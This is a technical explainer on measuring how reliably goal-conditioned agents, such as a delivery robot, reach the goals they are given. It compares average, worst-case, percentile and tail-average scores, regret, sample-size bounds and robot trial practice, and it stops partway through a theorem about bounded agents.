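# Measuring controllability over a goal space: average success, worst-case goals and held-out goals

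## Goals, success rates and the ways to combine them

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that takes a goal as an input, alongside its view of the current situation, and chooses actions to reach that goal. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal, has one task fixed in advance, whereas the operator of a goal-conditioned agent picks one of many goals at run time. Engineers call such an agent controllable, or steerable, if it reaches the goals it receives. This is hard to test because operators could issue far more goals than anyone can try. A tester has to choose some of them and then summarize the results in one or two numbers. The choice of goals and the choice of summary can each change which of two agents looks better.

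A delivery robot in an office building drives to whatever location an operator types in, such as the loading dock or room 214. It chooses its actions using a goal-conditioned policy, which is a function that takes the current state and the goal and returns a probability for each possible action. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. The definition also covers video-game characters and robot arms.

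### From a goal to a success rate

The goal space is the set of all goals that an operator could give the agent in a stated setting. For the robot, it might be every point on every floor or a list of 100 named rooms. A test also needs a rule for when the agent has reached a goal. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) treat each goal as a set of acceptable states, usually all those within some tolerance of a target point. They give the agent a fixed number of time steps to enter that set. In their trials with a simulated four-legged walker, the middle of the body had to come within 0.5 units of the target, on a square ten units wide. A looser tolerance or a longer time limit can only raise the scores, so any report of a result should state both.

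The per-goal success rate s(g) is the probability that the agent reaches goal g in time when the operator asks for g. Testers estimate it from repeated attempts. It also depends on the starting state (lobby or basement) and on the environment (doors open or shut, corridors empty or crowded). Most tests average over these, so s(g) already contains a choice about how to combine results. A 90% success rate for room 214 could mean that the agent succeeds 90% of the time from every starting point, or that it always succeeds from most starting points and always fails from the basement.

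The last ingredient is the evaluation distribution p(g), the rule by which testers draw goals from the goal space. Florensa and colleagues assumed a uniform draw, with every goal equally likely, and gave the name "coverage" to the resulting average:

coverage = the mean of s(g) over goals g drawn from p(g)

They trained their agents to maximize this number. Eight years later, Matthews and colleagues still define the training objective as an average over uniformly drawn goals, and they report mean success across all goals as their main result.

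### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the building has 100 goals and we must choose between two robots, agents A and B. Agent A reaches each goal 90% of the time. Agent B always reaches 90 of the goals and never reaches the other 10. They have the same coverage, but the other common scores distinguish between them in different ways.

| Score | How to compute it | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
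| Average | sum of p(g) × s(g) over all goals, here with p(g) = 1/100 | 90% | 90% |
| Worst case | lowest s(g) in the goal space | 90% | 0% |
| Percentile, setting aside 10% of goals | highest x such that s(g) ≥ x for at least 90% of goals | 90% | 100% |
| Percentile, setting aside 5% of goals | highest x such that s(g) ≥ x for at least 95% of goals | 90% | 0% |
| Tail average, worst 10% | mean s(g) over the 10% of goals with the lowest s(g) | 90% | 0% |
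| Tail average, worst 20% | mean s(g) over the 20% of goals with the lowest s(g) | 90% | 50% |
| Stratified | mean s(g) within each group of goals | 90% in every group | depends on the groups |

The average estimates the chance that the next request will succeed, provided the request is drawn from p(g). If half of real users' requests are for the ten goals that B cannot reach, B's average falls to 50% while A's does not change. Ordinary testing may not reveal this problem. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which describes agents trained on a huge space of simulated games, points out that averaging hides failures when the failed tasks make up only a small part of the task space.

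A worst-case score supports a much stronger claim. A weighted average can't fall below its smallest term, so A's average success rate is at least 90% for any mix of requests. The worst-case score is therefore the one to use when p(g) is unknown or when an adversary picks the goals.

Percentile scores depend on the share of goals that clear a bar, and they can change sharply with the cutoff. In the table, B beats A when the tester sets aside the lowest-scoring 10% of goals, but B's score drops to zero when the tester sets aside only 5%. Percentile scores also ignore whether the agent nearly succeeds or never succeeds on the goals below the cutoff. *Open-Ended Learning* still uses percentiles, after rescaling each task's score, and reports a range of them, which helps.

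The tail average avoids sudden jumps in the score. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) borrow it from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average success rate over the worst share α of tasks, so α = 1 gives the plain mean and α close to 0 gives the minimum. For agent B, the score rises smoothly from 0% at α = 0.1 through 50% at α = 0.2 to 90% at α = 1. At α = 0.1, the score is the average success rate that customers can expect if their requests fall in the worst tenth of goals.

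Greenberg and colleagues average over attempts within each task before taking the worst tasks. This order lets their formula distinguish the two agents. Each agent fails one attempt in ten, so pooling all attempts and taking the worst 10% would leave only failures and score both agents at zero.

Stratified scores report success separately for groups of goals fixed before the test, such as near goals and far goals. If B's ten bad goals are all among the 20 rooms on the top floor, B scores 50% there and 100% everywhere else. If they are spread evenly over the floors, B scores 90% on every floor and again looks exactly like A. The method therefore depends on how well the tester guesses where failures cluster. Sometimes the guess is easy, as in the survival game Craftax, where Matthews and colleagues tested their training method, LEO, on 512 goals ranging from standing next to a tree to crafting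 a diamond pickaxe. LEO had a better overall mean than the standard methods, but the results for individual goals showed that it did better on many hard goals and often worse on easy ones.

### What a second try changes

If each agent can retry after a failure and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − s(g))^k. Agent A fails by chance, so its success rate on every goal rises from 90% to 99% with a second try and to 99.9% with a third. Agent B's average stays at 90% however many tries it gets, because it can never reach the remaining goals.

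Some measures of reliability nevertheless rank B higher. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes average success over runs from the fraction of tasks an agent completes in all n runs. Over five runs, agent A has a 0.9^5 chance, about 59%, of completing a given goal every time, while B completes 90% of its goals every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as consistent success or consistent failure on the same task, and B is perfectly consistent by that definition.

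That ranking is reasonable. An operator who has the list of B's ten bad goals can plan around them, and where a failed attempt does damage, a retry doesn't undo it. But B's advantage depends on having the list. A tester who tries each goal once will see about 90 successes from either robot. By trying each goal a second time, the tester can start to tell them apart, because B will fail on the same ten goals again, while A will fail both times on only one goal on average.

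### Goals that no agent can reach

If we add ten bricked-up rooms to the robot's list, making 110 goals in all, both averages drop to about 82%. The worst-case score becomes 0% for A, B and any other robot that could be built, so it no longer measures anything about the robot. Greenberg and colleagues note that in some medical treatments a fatal outcome is unavoidable, and optimising the minimum may then produce no meaningful result. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in training. A maze-building program rewarded only for making the agent fail could earn that reward by walling off the goal.

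One fix is a feasibility filter, which drops impossible goals before scoring. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, define "success coverage" as average success over valid goals, which are those the environment allows the agent to reach. To estimate it, they divide the valid region into a regular grid and draw 30 test goals uniformly within each cell. Florensa and colleagues also plotted their walker's results over feasible goals. Feasibility also mattered in another of their test settings, where the agent could move within only 20% of the full square, and that share shrank as they added dimensions.

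The designer of a maze knows where the walls are, and so which goals are feasible, but in most other environments nobody has a list of what is possible. One agent's failure to reach a goal is weak evidence that the goal is impossible. Matthews and colleagues found that a standard network never achieved the Craftax goal of holding a piece of coal, yet the same kind of network learned a strong policy for it when LEO trained alongside and supplied some early successes. Counting a goal as feasible only if the agent has reached it also inflates the agent's success rate. For agent B, this would exclude all ten failures and raise the rate to 100%.

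The other repair is to score regret, the shortfall between the agent's result on a goal and the best achievable result:

regret(g) = s*(g) − s(g), where s*(g) is the highest success rate that any policy could reach on g

For a goal in a bricked-up room, the best possible success rate and the robot's own are both zero, so the regret is zero. If a perfect robot could reach the 100 real goals every time, the largest regret is 10 percentage points for A and 100 for B, so the worst case distinguishes them again. Dennis and colleagues prove a theorem that supports using regret in this way. It has two conditions. First, outcomes divide into successes and failures, and the gap in reward between the two classes is larger than the spread of rewards within either. Second, some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Under these conditions, any policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds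 wherever success is possible. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which can't simply be assumed for a large goal space.

In practice s*(g) is unknown too. Dennis and colleagues replace it with the result of a second agent trained on the same environments, and take the difference between the two agents' results. If the second agent is weak, the estimate is too low, and a hard goal that both agents fail can't be distinguished from an impossible one, such as reaching a bricked-up room.

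Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify a further weakness of worst-case regret in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the largest regret cannot fall any further, improvements elsewhere don't change the score, and training on that objective stalls. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two identical doors and a robot has time to open only one. The robot must guess, so its regret is at least 50 points in one of the two possible layouts. At that minimum, a robot that fails half the time everywhere else has the same largest regret as one that always succeeds everywhere else. A tester who reports the largest regret should therefore also report an average or a tail average.

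### Possible, obtainable on request, and from every start

A low s(g) is open to more than one reading. Suppose the robot's room numbers are off by two, so that typing 214 sends it to room 216. Every room is within its power, and every request fails. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit for testing language and image generators, separate the questions that get tangled here:

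- Reachability: from a given starting point, does some input produce the outcome?
- Calibration: does asking for the outcome produce it?
- Controllability: can some input produce the outcome from every starting point?

The per-goal success rate measures calibration. The off-by-two robot scores zero on it, though an operator who worked out the offset could steer the robot perfectly. Models can also be equally controllable but differ in calibration. Cheng and colleagues asked small language models for text at a chosen level of formality. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could both reach the whole scale within five turns of dialogue, but Qwen's output followed the requested level more closely.

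Requiring success from every starting point is strict, and Cheng and colleagues relax this to a stated share, 1 − α, of starting points. (Their α counts neglected starting points; the α in the tail average counts goals.) In their example, there are four possible conversation openings, and users request sentences of one to ten words. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, so with α = 0.25 all four lengths belong to the controllable set. But the three openings need not be the same for each length. Each opening could rule out a different length, so that no user could obtain all four lengths from any opening. This is the same pattern as Agent B's, but spread over starting points.

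### Steering through intermediate goals

People who oversee an agent often direct it step by step, for example to go to the corridor, wait, and come back to the dock. Suppose a job takes five different intermediate goals, picked at random from the original 100. Agent A completes the job 59% of the time without retries and 95% of the time with one retry per step. Agent B completes it about 58% of the time, and retries don't help. If the job always includes one of the ten bad goals, B never completes it. The goals that matter most to an overseer, such as stopping short or turning back, may also be rare in ordinary use and so carry little weight in p(g).

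A robotics experiment gives an example of being stuck at such a step. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to accept several styles of command, including named subtasks, simple motions and points in the camera image. A person free to use any style solved nearly 100% of the test tasks, and did worse when confined to a single style. The team also had a vision-language model give the commands, using only named subtasks. In one case the arm mistook a mushroom for a hammer. Even if the model detected the error, it could only reissue "reach for the hammer", and the arm repeated the mistake. The arm could still reach the hammer if the model was allowed to use motion commands, which let it direct the gripper up and to the right, towards the handle.

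Measures designed around human control can have the same weakness as coverage. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes to score the steerability of coding agents by letting a user intervene partway through a task and measuring how closely the agent's next actions match what the intervention called for. The score averages this similarity over interventions, so an agent that follows almost every correction but always ignores one particular kind would still score well.

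## How many goals and environments a claim requires

So far we have treated every s(g) as known, but a tester sees only successes and failures on a limited number of trials. The number of trials a claim requires depends much more on the kind of claim than on the size of the goal space. Several hundred goals are enough to estimate an average, whether the building has a thousand rooms or a million. A guarantee about the worst room can require testing nearly every room.

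### An average

Suppose the tester draws a goal from p(g) and a random starting point, sends the robot once, and writes down 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The expected value of each record is the average success. If the n draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their mean can stray from the true average:

P(error of t or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted risk δ and solving for n gives

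n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For an error below 5 points at 95% confidence, t and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives 738 goals with one trial each. Because n grows with 1/t², reducing the error to below 1 point raises the number to 18,445.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) names Hoeffding's inequality among the standard tools for robot trials. The inequality assumes only that the draws are independent and the scores lie between fixed limits, so it also covers partial credit, but it requires more trials because it is so general. For success-or-failure scores, the usual normal approximation needs at most 385 goals for the same precision. However, the approximation becomes unreliable in small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact calculations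 with the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes, remain reliable in small tests and need fewer trials than Hoeffding's inequality.

### A limit on the share of failing goals

An operator may care less about the average than about whether hardly any goals fail. Suppose the robot always fails on a share ε of the goals. The chance that n random goals all miss that share is (1−ε)^n. If this chance is δ or less, a test without a single failure rules out so large a share with confidence 1−δ. The requirement is therefore

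n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε)

If a system succeeds on all 59 goals tested, it can be said with 95% confidence to fail on at most 5% of goals. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 goals without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n.

A tester can also allow some failures. The 5% claim requires 93 goals with one failure allowed, 124 with two and 153 with three. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a closed-form bound for m allowed failures, n ≥ (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ))) / ε. The bound is conservative, giving 129 goals for one allowed failure where the exact calculation gives 93. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test. Someone who plans for 59 goals, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 has given the robot two chances to pass. If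 the robot fails on 5% of goals, its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

If the robot's results vary between attempts at the same goal, "failing goal" needs a definition, because a room it reaches only half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single trial. With 95% confidence, 59 trials without a failure limit the average failure rate across goals to 5%. At most 10% of goals can then fail at least half the time, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 5%.

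Control engineers reached the same formula in the 1990s from the more general question of whether a controller would still work for every permitted combination of uncertain physical parameters, such as masses and friction. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, note that many exact versions of this problem are NP-hard, so computing time can become impractical as the problem grows. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997), Tempo, Bai and Dabbene proposed using random draws of the parameters instead and gave explicit bounds on how many are needed.

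In their approach, the engineer draws N cases at random, gives each a numerical score and keeps the lowest score. If N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε)), then with confidence 1−δ, at most a share ε of all cases score below that observed minimum. This is the earlier formula with the signs of the numerator and denominator reversed, and the proof is the same. The observed minimum can lie above the worst share ε of cases only if all N draws missed those cases.

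For the delivery robot, the score could be how far from the target it stops. If the largest distance in 59 random runs is 40 cm, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of runs would end farther away than that. The tester doesn't have to choose the 40 cm threshold in advance, and 59 runs are enough however many dimensions the goal space has.

The scenario approach extends the result to designs that an engineer has tuned on the sampled cases. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, set out its main theorem, which covers convex problems, where any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. If the engineer chooses d numbers to suit all N cases, the chance that the design fails on more than a share ε of new cases is at most

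the sum, for i from 0 to d−1, of C(N, i) × ε^i × (1−ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of N. With d = 1 this is (1−ε)^N, and 59 cases are again enough for 5%. With d = 2 the requirement is 93, so each extra tuned number costs as much as one more allowed failure. The theorem is no help to someone who trains a neural network on the test goals, because the problem is not convex and d would run into the millions.

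In a second paper from the same laboratory, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used the idea twice on a four-legged robot. They first compared the robot with its simulator on random states and commands and recorded the largest discrepancy. They then added disturbances of up to that size to the simulator, ran the controller from random starting conditions, and recorded the lowest safety score. The controller that passed then steered the real robot around obstacles without further tuning.

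None of these bounds limits how badly the agent can do on its worst goal. In a space of a million goals, a test of 2,995 goals with no failures is compatible with 1,000 goals that always fail. If one of 100 rooms is bad, the tester has to visit 95 different rooms to have a 95% chance of finding it. In a continuous space, a single bad point has no chance of turning up in a random sample.

The share also depends on p(g). In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu proved that when the true distribution is unknown and performance varies smoothly, uniform sampling needs the fewest samples by two worst-case criteria. That is a good reason to sample uniformly, but the resulting 5% is still a share of floor space, and real requests may concentrate in that 5%.

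### Percentiles and tail averages

Estimating a percentile takes about as many goals as estimating an average, if one run is enough to score each goal. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the entire distribution of a robot's scores at once. A simpler version of its bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, requires n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²) goals for a margin of t at confidence 1 − δ. With 600 random goals, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share of runs below any cutoff is at most 5 percentage points higher than the observed share. Because this holds for all cutoffs at once, the tester may pick the percentile after seeing the results.

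Averaging over the worst 10% of goals takes very roughly ten times as many goals for similar precision, because only a tenth of the sampled goals contribute to the average. It also requires repeated trials to estimate each goal's success rate, and noise in those estimates makes the result too low. If agent A has a true success rate of 90% on every goal and makes ten attempts at each of a large number of goals, its worst tenth will average about 72%, because the goals that rank as worst are the ones where it had bad luck.

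### Why repeated trials do not replace goals

Suppose the tester draws G goals and tries each m times. Let p be average success and τ² the variance of s(g) from one goal to another. A single outcome has total variance p(1−p), of which τ² comes from differences between goals and the rest from chance within a goal. Averaging over G goals divides both parts by G, but repetition shrinks only the second:

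Var = τ²/G + (p(1−p) − τ²)/(Gm)

Suppose a robot is tested on five goals with 50 trials each, and it always reaches four of the goals and never reaches the fifth. The estimate of p is 0.8, and τ² is 0.16, the same as p(1−p), so the second term is zero and the standard error is √(0.16/5), or about 0.18. The 250 trials therefore estimate average success no more precisely than five trials would, one per goal. A tester who treated the 250 outcomes as independent would get a standard error of √(0.16/250), or about 0.025, and report an interval about seven times too narrow.

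For a fixed number of trials, running one trial per goal estimates the average at least as precisely as repeating trials on fewer goals. With 250 goals and one trial each, the standard error is 0.019 for both agent A and agent B. With five goals and 50 trials each, it stays at 0.019 for A, whose goals are all equally hard, but rises to 0.13 for B, whose goals vary in difficulty.

Repeating trials on the same goal makes sense if a new goal takes a lot of work to set up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. If setting up a goal takes c times as much work as running a trial, the best number of attempts per goal is the square root of c ×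 (within-goal variance / τ²), where τ² is the variance of success rates between goals. In Miller's case the within-goal variance is twice τ², so if setting up a goal takes as much work as eight trials, the best number is four.

Goals can also come in batches, such as rooms along one corridor, and the same arithmetic then applies to goals within a batch. The variance is multiplied by a design effect, 1 + (V−1)ρ, where V is the number of items from each source and ρ is the share of variance between sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a language model on GSM-Symbolic, whose many school arithmetic templates each generate a family of similar problems, and kept the number of problems at 100 throughout.

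| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | How often a nominal 95% interval held the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so the tester could not have detected the problem from its width. With ρ near 0.74, as in Qiu's data, 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Shared sources matter less when items from the same source vary more. In the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the code repository accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results.

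A tester can correct for clustering afterwards by computing clustered standard errors. Miller found that this tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. But the correction uses the sources in the test to estimate the variation between sources, and a test may have very few. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single repository, intervals computed by resampling whole repositories never contained the true score. Using estimates of ρ from earlier tests fixed most of this problem, so a robotics team with only a few test sites could use previous projects to estimate the variation between sites.

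### Environments and training runs

Whether variation between goals matters depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise between repeated answers to the same question from noise due to which questions were sampled. A claim about a fixed list of goals only has to account for the first kind. If the robot will only ever go to the 100 rooms, the tester should send it to all 100, more than once each. A broader claim requires new samples of whatever it generalizes over, such as goals or environments.

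| Claim | What the tester must draw afresh |
|---|---|
| This robot reaches these 100 rooms | trials |
| This robot reaches rooms throughout this building | rooms |
| This robot works in office buildings | buildings, with rooms in each |
| This training method produces robots that work in office buildings | training runs, with several buildings for each robot |

Each level of sampling adds a term to the variance, and only more samples at that level can reduce that term. If average success varies between buildings with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test in four buildings has a standard error of at least 5 points, even with ten thousand rooms in each.

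The formula for failing shares applies to buildings too. A robot that performs perfectly in three randomly chosen buildings could still fail in up to 63% of buildings, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires perfect performance in 59 buildings. The formula also applies to training runs, because reinforcement learning starts from random settings and two runs of the same program can produce agents with different weaknesses. After five good runs, up to 45% of runs could still turn out badly, at the same confidence. A researcher who recommends the method has to account for this variation between runs, but an operator who will use only one particular trained agent does not.

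*Memory Without Curation*, a 2026 robotics paper, pools outcomes over a benchmark's tasks and computes one interval from the total. The paper states that its intervals reflect the number of attempts and leave out variation across tasks. Such an interval is valid for those tasks, but it can't be used to judge how the robot would do on another one.

### The lowest observed score

The lowest score in a test can be too high or too low. It tends to be too high when few goals are tested, because the sample may miss the bad ones. A tester who tries five random goals has a 59% chance of missing all of agent B's bad goals and recording a minimum of 100%.

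With many goals and few trials, the lowest observed success rate tends to be too low. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every goal and makes ten attempts at each of its 100 goals. For any one goal, the chance of six successes or fewer is only 1.3%. The chance that at least one goal out of 100 does that badly is 1 − (1 − 0.0128)^100, or about 72%, and there is a 15% chance that some goal scores five or lower. An evaluator could therefore report a 60% success rate for the worst room when the robot is equally likely to succeed in every room.

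The remedy is to use the first round only to choose which rooms to retest, and to estimate their success rates from new trials. The tester sends the robot to the lowest-scoring room 50 more times and discards the original ten results. A room with a true success rate of 90% should now give about 45 successes, and one with a true rate of 60% about 30. The new success rate is an unbiased estimate for that room, but another room may have a lower true rate and have scored well in the first round by chance. Retesting the ten lowest-scoring rooms makes it less likely that the tester will miss the worst room, but reporting the lowest of the ten new results brings back some of the original bias.

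A tester who wants guarantees for many goals or groups together has to divide the accepted risk among them, which is the Bonferroni correction. Showing at 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time in one room takes 29 attempts without a failure. For 100 rooms together, the accepted risk per room is 0.05/100, so each room needs 73 attempts without a failure, or 7,300 in total. Even a robot with a true success rate of 99% in every room would fail about 73 of the 7,300 attempts, so a realistic plan has to allow for failures and needs even more attempts.

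Stratified scores need fewer trials because there are fewer groups. To estimate the average for each of ten floors within 5 points, all at once, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,199 trials per floor, or 11,990 in total, against 738 for the building as a whole. *CORE-RL* (2026) takes this joint approach to agents trained by reinforcement learning, with one guarantee meant to hold over a whole family of operating conditions. Simulation makes this practical. The evaluation used 10,000 runs for each combination of agent and disturbance, which is enough to estimate a single average within 1.4 points by Hoeffding's inequality.

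### What a smoothness assumption buys

To draw conclusions about untested goals in a continuous space, a tester has to assume that they resemble the tested ones. The usual assumption, called Lipschitz continuity, is that the success rate changes by at most L per unit of distance between goals. The tester can scale the goal space to a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and define the distance between two goals as their largest difference along any axis. If the tester then divides the space into small cubes with sides of 2η/L and tests the centre of each, every goal lies within η/L of a tested centre. Its success rate is therefore at most η below the rate at that centre, so the lowest rate among the centres, minus η, is a lower bound on the worst case.

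The number of small cubes is (L/2η)^d. With L = 2 and η = 0.1, this is 10^d, or 100 goals in two dimensions and a million in six. Specifying a position on a floor takes two dimensions, while specifying the position and orientation of an object that a robot arm must place takes six.

These counts assume that the tester knows the rate at each grid point exactly. If the tester has to estimate the rates, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,521 trials at each of the 100 grid points, or 152,100 in all, are enough for 95% confidence that no rate is overestimated by more than 5 percentage points. The guaranteed rate is then the lowest observed rate minus 15 percentage points. For the million grid points in six dimensions, the same calculation gives more than three billion trials.

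Smoothness can also turn a limit on the failing share into a worst-case bound. If one goal has a very low success rate, its neighbours must have fairly low rates too, and together they fill a volume that random sampling is likely to hit. If at most a share ε of goals have a success rate below x, then no goal can have a success rate below x − L × ε^(1/d). With L = 2 and ε = 1%, this bound is 20 points below x in two dimensions. In six dimensions it is 93 points below x, so it guarantees almost nothing.

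Walls break the assumption. Two points 20 cm apart on opposite sides of a wall may be a minute's drive apart, or one may be unreachable. Success can then drop from 100% to zero over almost no distance, and no finite L describes it. Measuring distance along the robot's route instead of in a straight line helps with ordinary walls, since it places the two points far apart, but it helps little with a doorway that is one centimetre too narrow. Manipulation has the same difficulty even without walls, because the equations of motion change form whenever a finger makes or breaks contact (Abuelsamen, 2026, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands).

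Even if some L exists, the tester has to know its value. The steepest slope between tested goals gives only a lower bound on L, because success may drop more sharply somewhere between them. L = 2 is a strong assumption, because it implies that if the robot never reaches a certain goal, it succeeds at most 50% of the time on every goal within a quarter of the width of the space. This rules out small pockets of failure, which are what a worst-case test looks for.

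### Practice in physical robot tests

Physical trials take time, and robotics papers use far smaller numbers than those above. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands, of which 89 include experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a clear count for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common value is 10. Ten successes in ten trials show only that the success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a broader survey, reports that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 independent trials of each. It also notes that robot trials are often not independent, because they share a setup, an operator or a long continuous session.

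Vincent and colleagues show what 50 trials per setting can establish. They tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with the table otherwise empty during training. The arm succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with extra objects of other colours. The 95% lower bounds on the true success rates were 3.5% and 64.1%, so they could claim that the arm meets a 60% requirement in the second setting. They used an exact binomial bound, tightened slightly by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same 38 successes gives a lower bound of only 58.7%, which falls short of the requirement.

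Vincent and colleagues also say that for such a bound to be valid, the testers should fix the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions beforehand. They should not continue until the results look good, or let the scene change partway through, for example as evening light fades. Vincent and colleagues checked the procedure in simulation on five tasks with altered colours, computing 100 bounds per task from 40 trials each. The bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The simulations also show that intuition predicts failures poorly. Changing the object's colour made the policies for moving a can and fitting a square part much worse, but made little difference to lifting a cube.

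The ice experiment's 100 trials bound s(g) in two settings, but they all concern one goal, so they don't show how s(g) varies between goals. Experiments typically run many trials on few goals. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) tested a robot on five tasks with 30 attempts each. The robot assembled a gear in 25 of its 30 attempts, for which the paper gives a 95% interval of 66.4% to 92.7%. If the five tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, even perfect scores on all of them would only show, at 95% confidence, that the robot fails on no more than 45% of possible tasks.

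Claims about unfamiliar objects have the same gap. Abuelsamen calculates that testing 20 new objects with five trials each gives an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. Reducing that to 10 points requires about 93 different objects, and running more trials with the same 20 would not be enough. Forty of the surveyed papers report how many unfamiliar objects they tested, and half of these papers used ten or fewer.

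*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends publishing counts along with percentages. Its example compares a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) with one that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). Despite this gap, there is roughly a one-in-nine chance that the second policy is better, if every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. Abuelsamen describes a stricter protocol from the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 physical attempts per task, policy and condition. The policies run in random order, the evaluators don't know which one is running, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for the multiple comparisons.

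Other methods need fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines partial credit with sequential tests, which let a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without raising the risk of error. According to Abuelsamen, partial credit can settle a comparison in 18 trials that would take 80 with pass-or-fail scoring.

Badithela and colleagues use simulation to supplement a small number of physical trials. They draw many combinations of objects and starting positions, simulate all of them, and run a random subset on the real robot. They then correct the simulated average by the average difference between real and simulated results on that subset. Since every physical trial uses a new combination, the resulting interval accounts for variation between environments. In their experiments, the method needed 20 to 25% fewer physical trials. It provides no savings where the simulator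 predicts real results poorly. Abuelsamen cites an example of such a mismatch, in which a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones.

Abuelsamen's proposed protocol, which nobody has yet run, would require 942 physical attempts to compare two policies on three tasks. At one minute per attempt, that would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. The results would apply only to those three tasks.

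## Proofs about agents that must succeed at every goal

Random testing can put an upper bound on the share of goals on which an agent fails, but in a large goal space it can't show that the agent succeeds at all of them. Some theorists instead assume that an agent meets a fixed standard on every goal up to some level of complexity, and prove what else must be true of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't meet any such standard once goals become complex enough. The two results are compatible because Richens and colleagues fix the complexity of the goals, while Lu and colleagues let it grow without limit.

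### Goals made of sub-goals

Both papers describe the environment as a finite set of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed transition probability P. For the delivery robot, one such probability could be the 50% chance that a sticky door opens when pushed. The agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

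A sub-goal requires a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal puts sub-goals in order and may include alternatives, such as "go to the dock and then to room 214, or find the porter". Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. "Eventually" has no time limit, but most practical tests stop the agent after a set number of steps.

Richens and colleagues call an agent bounded if, for every composite goal of depth up to n,

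success ≥ (1−δ) × the best success that any policy could achieve

This standard limits an agent's worst-case regret to a share of the best possible result. With δ = 0.1, an agent needs a 90% success rate on a goal that a perfect agent always reaches, but only 9% on a goal that a perfect agent reaches 10% of the time. An agent that meets this standard may therefore still fail most of an operator's requests.

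### What the guarantee implies

The theorem covers deterministic agents, which always choose the same action given the same history and goal. From the choices of a bounded agent, a tester can compute an estimate P̂ of any transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

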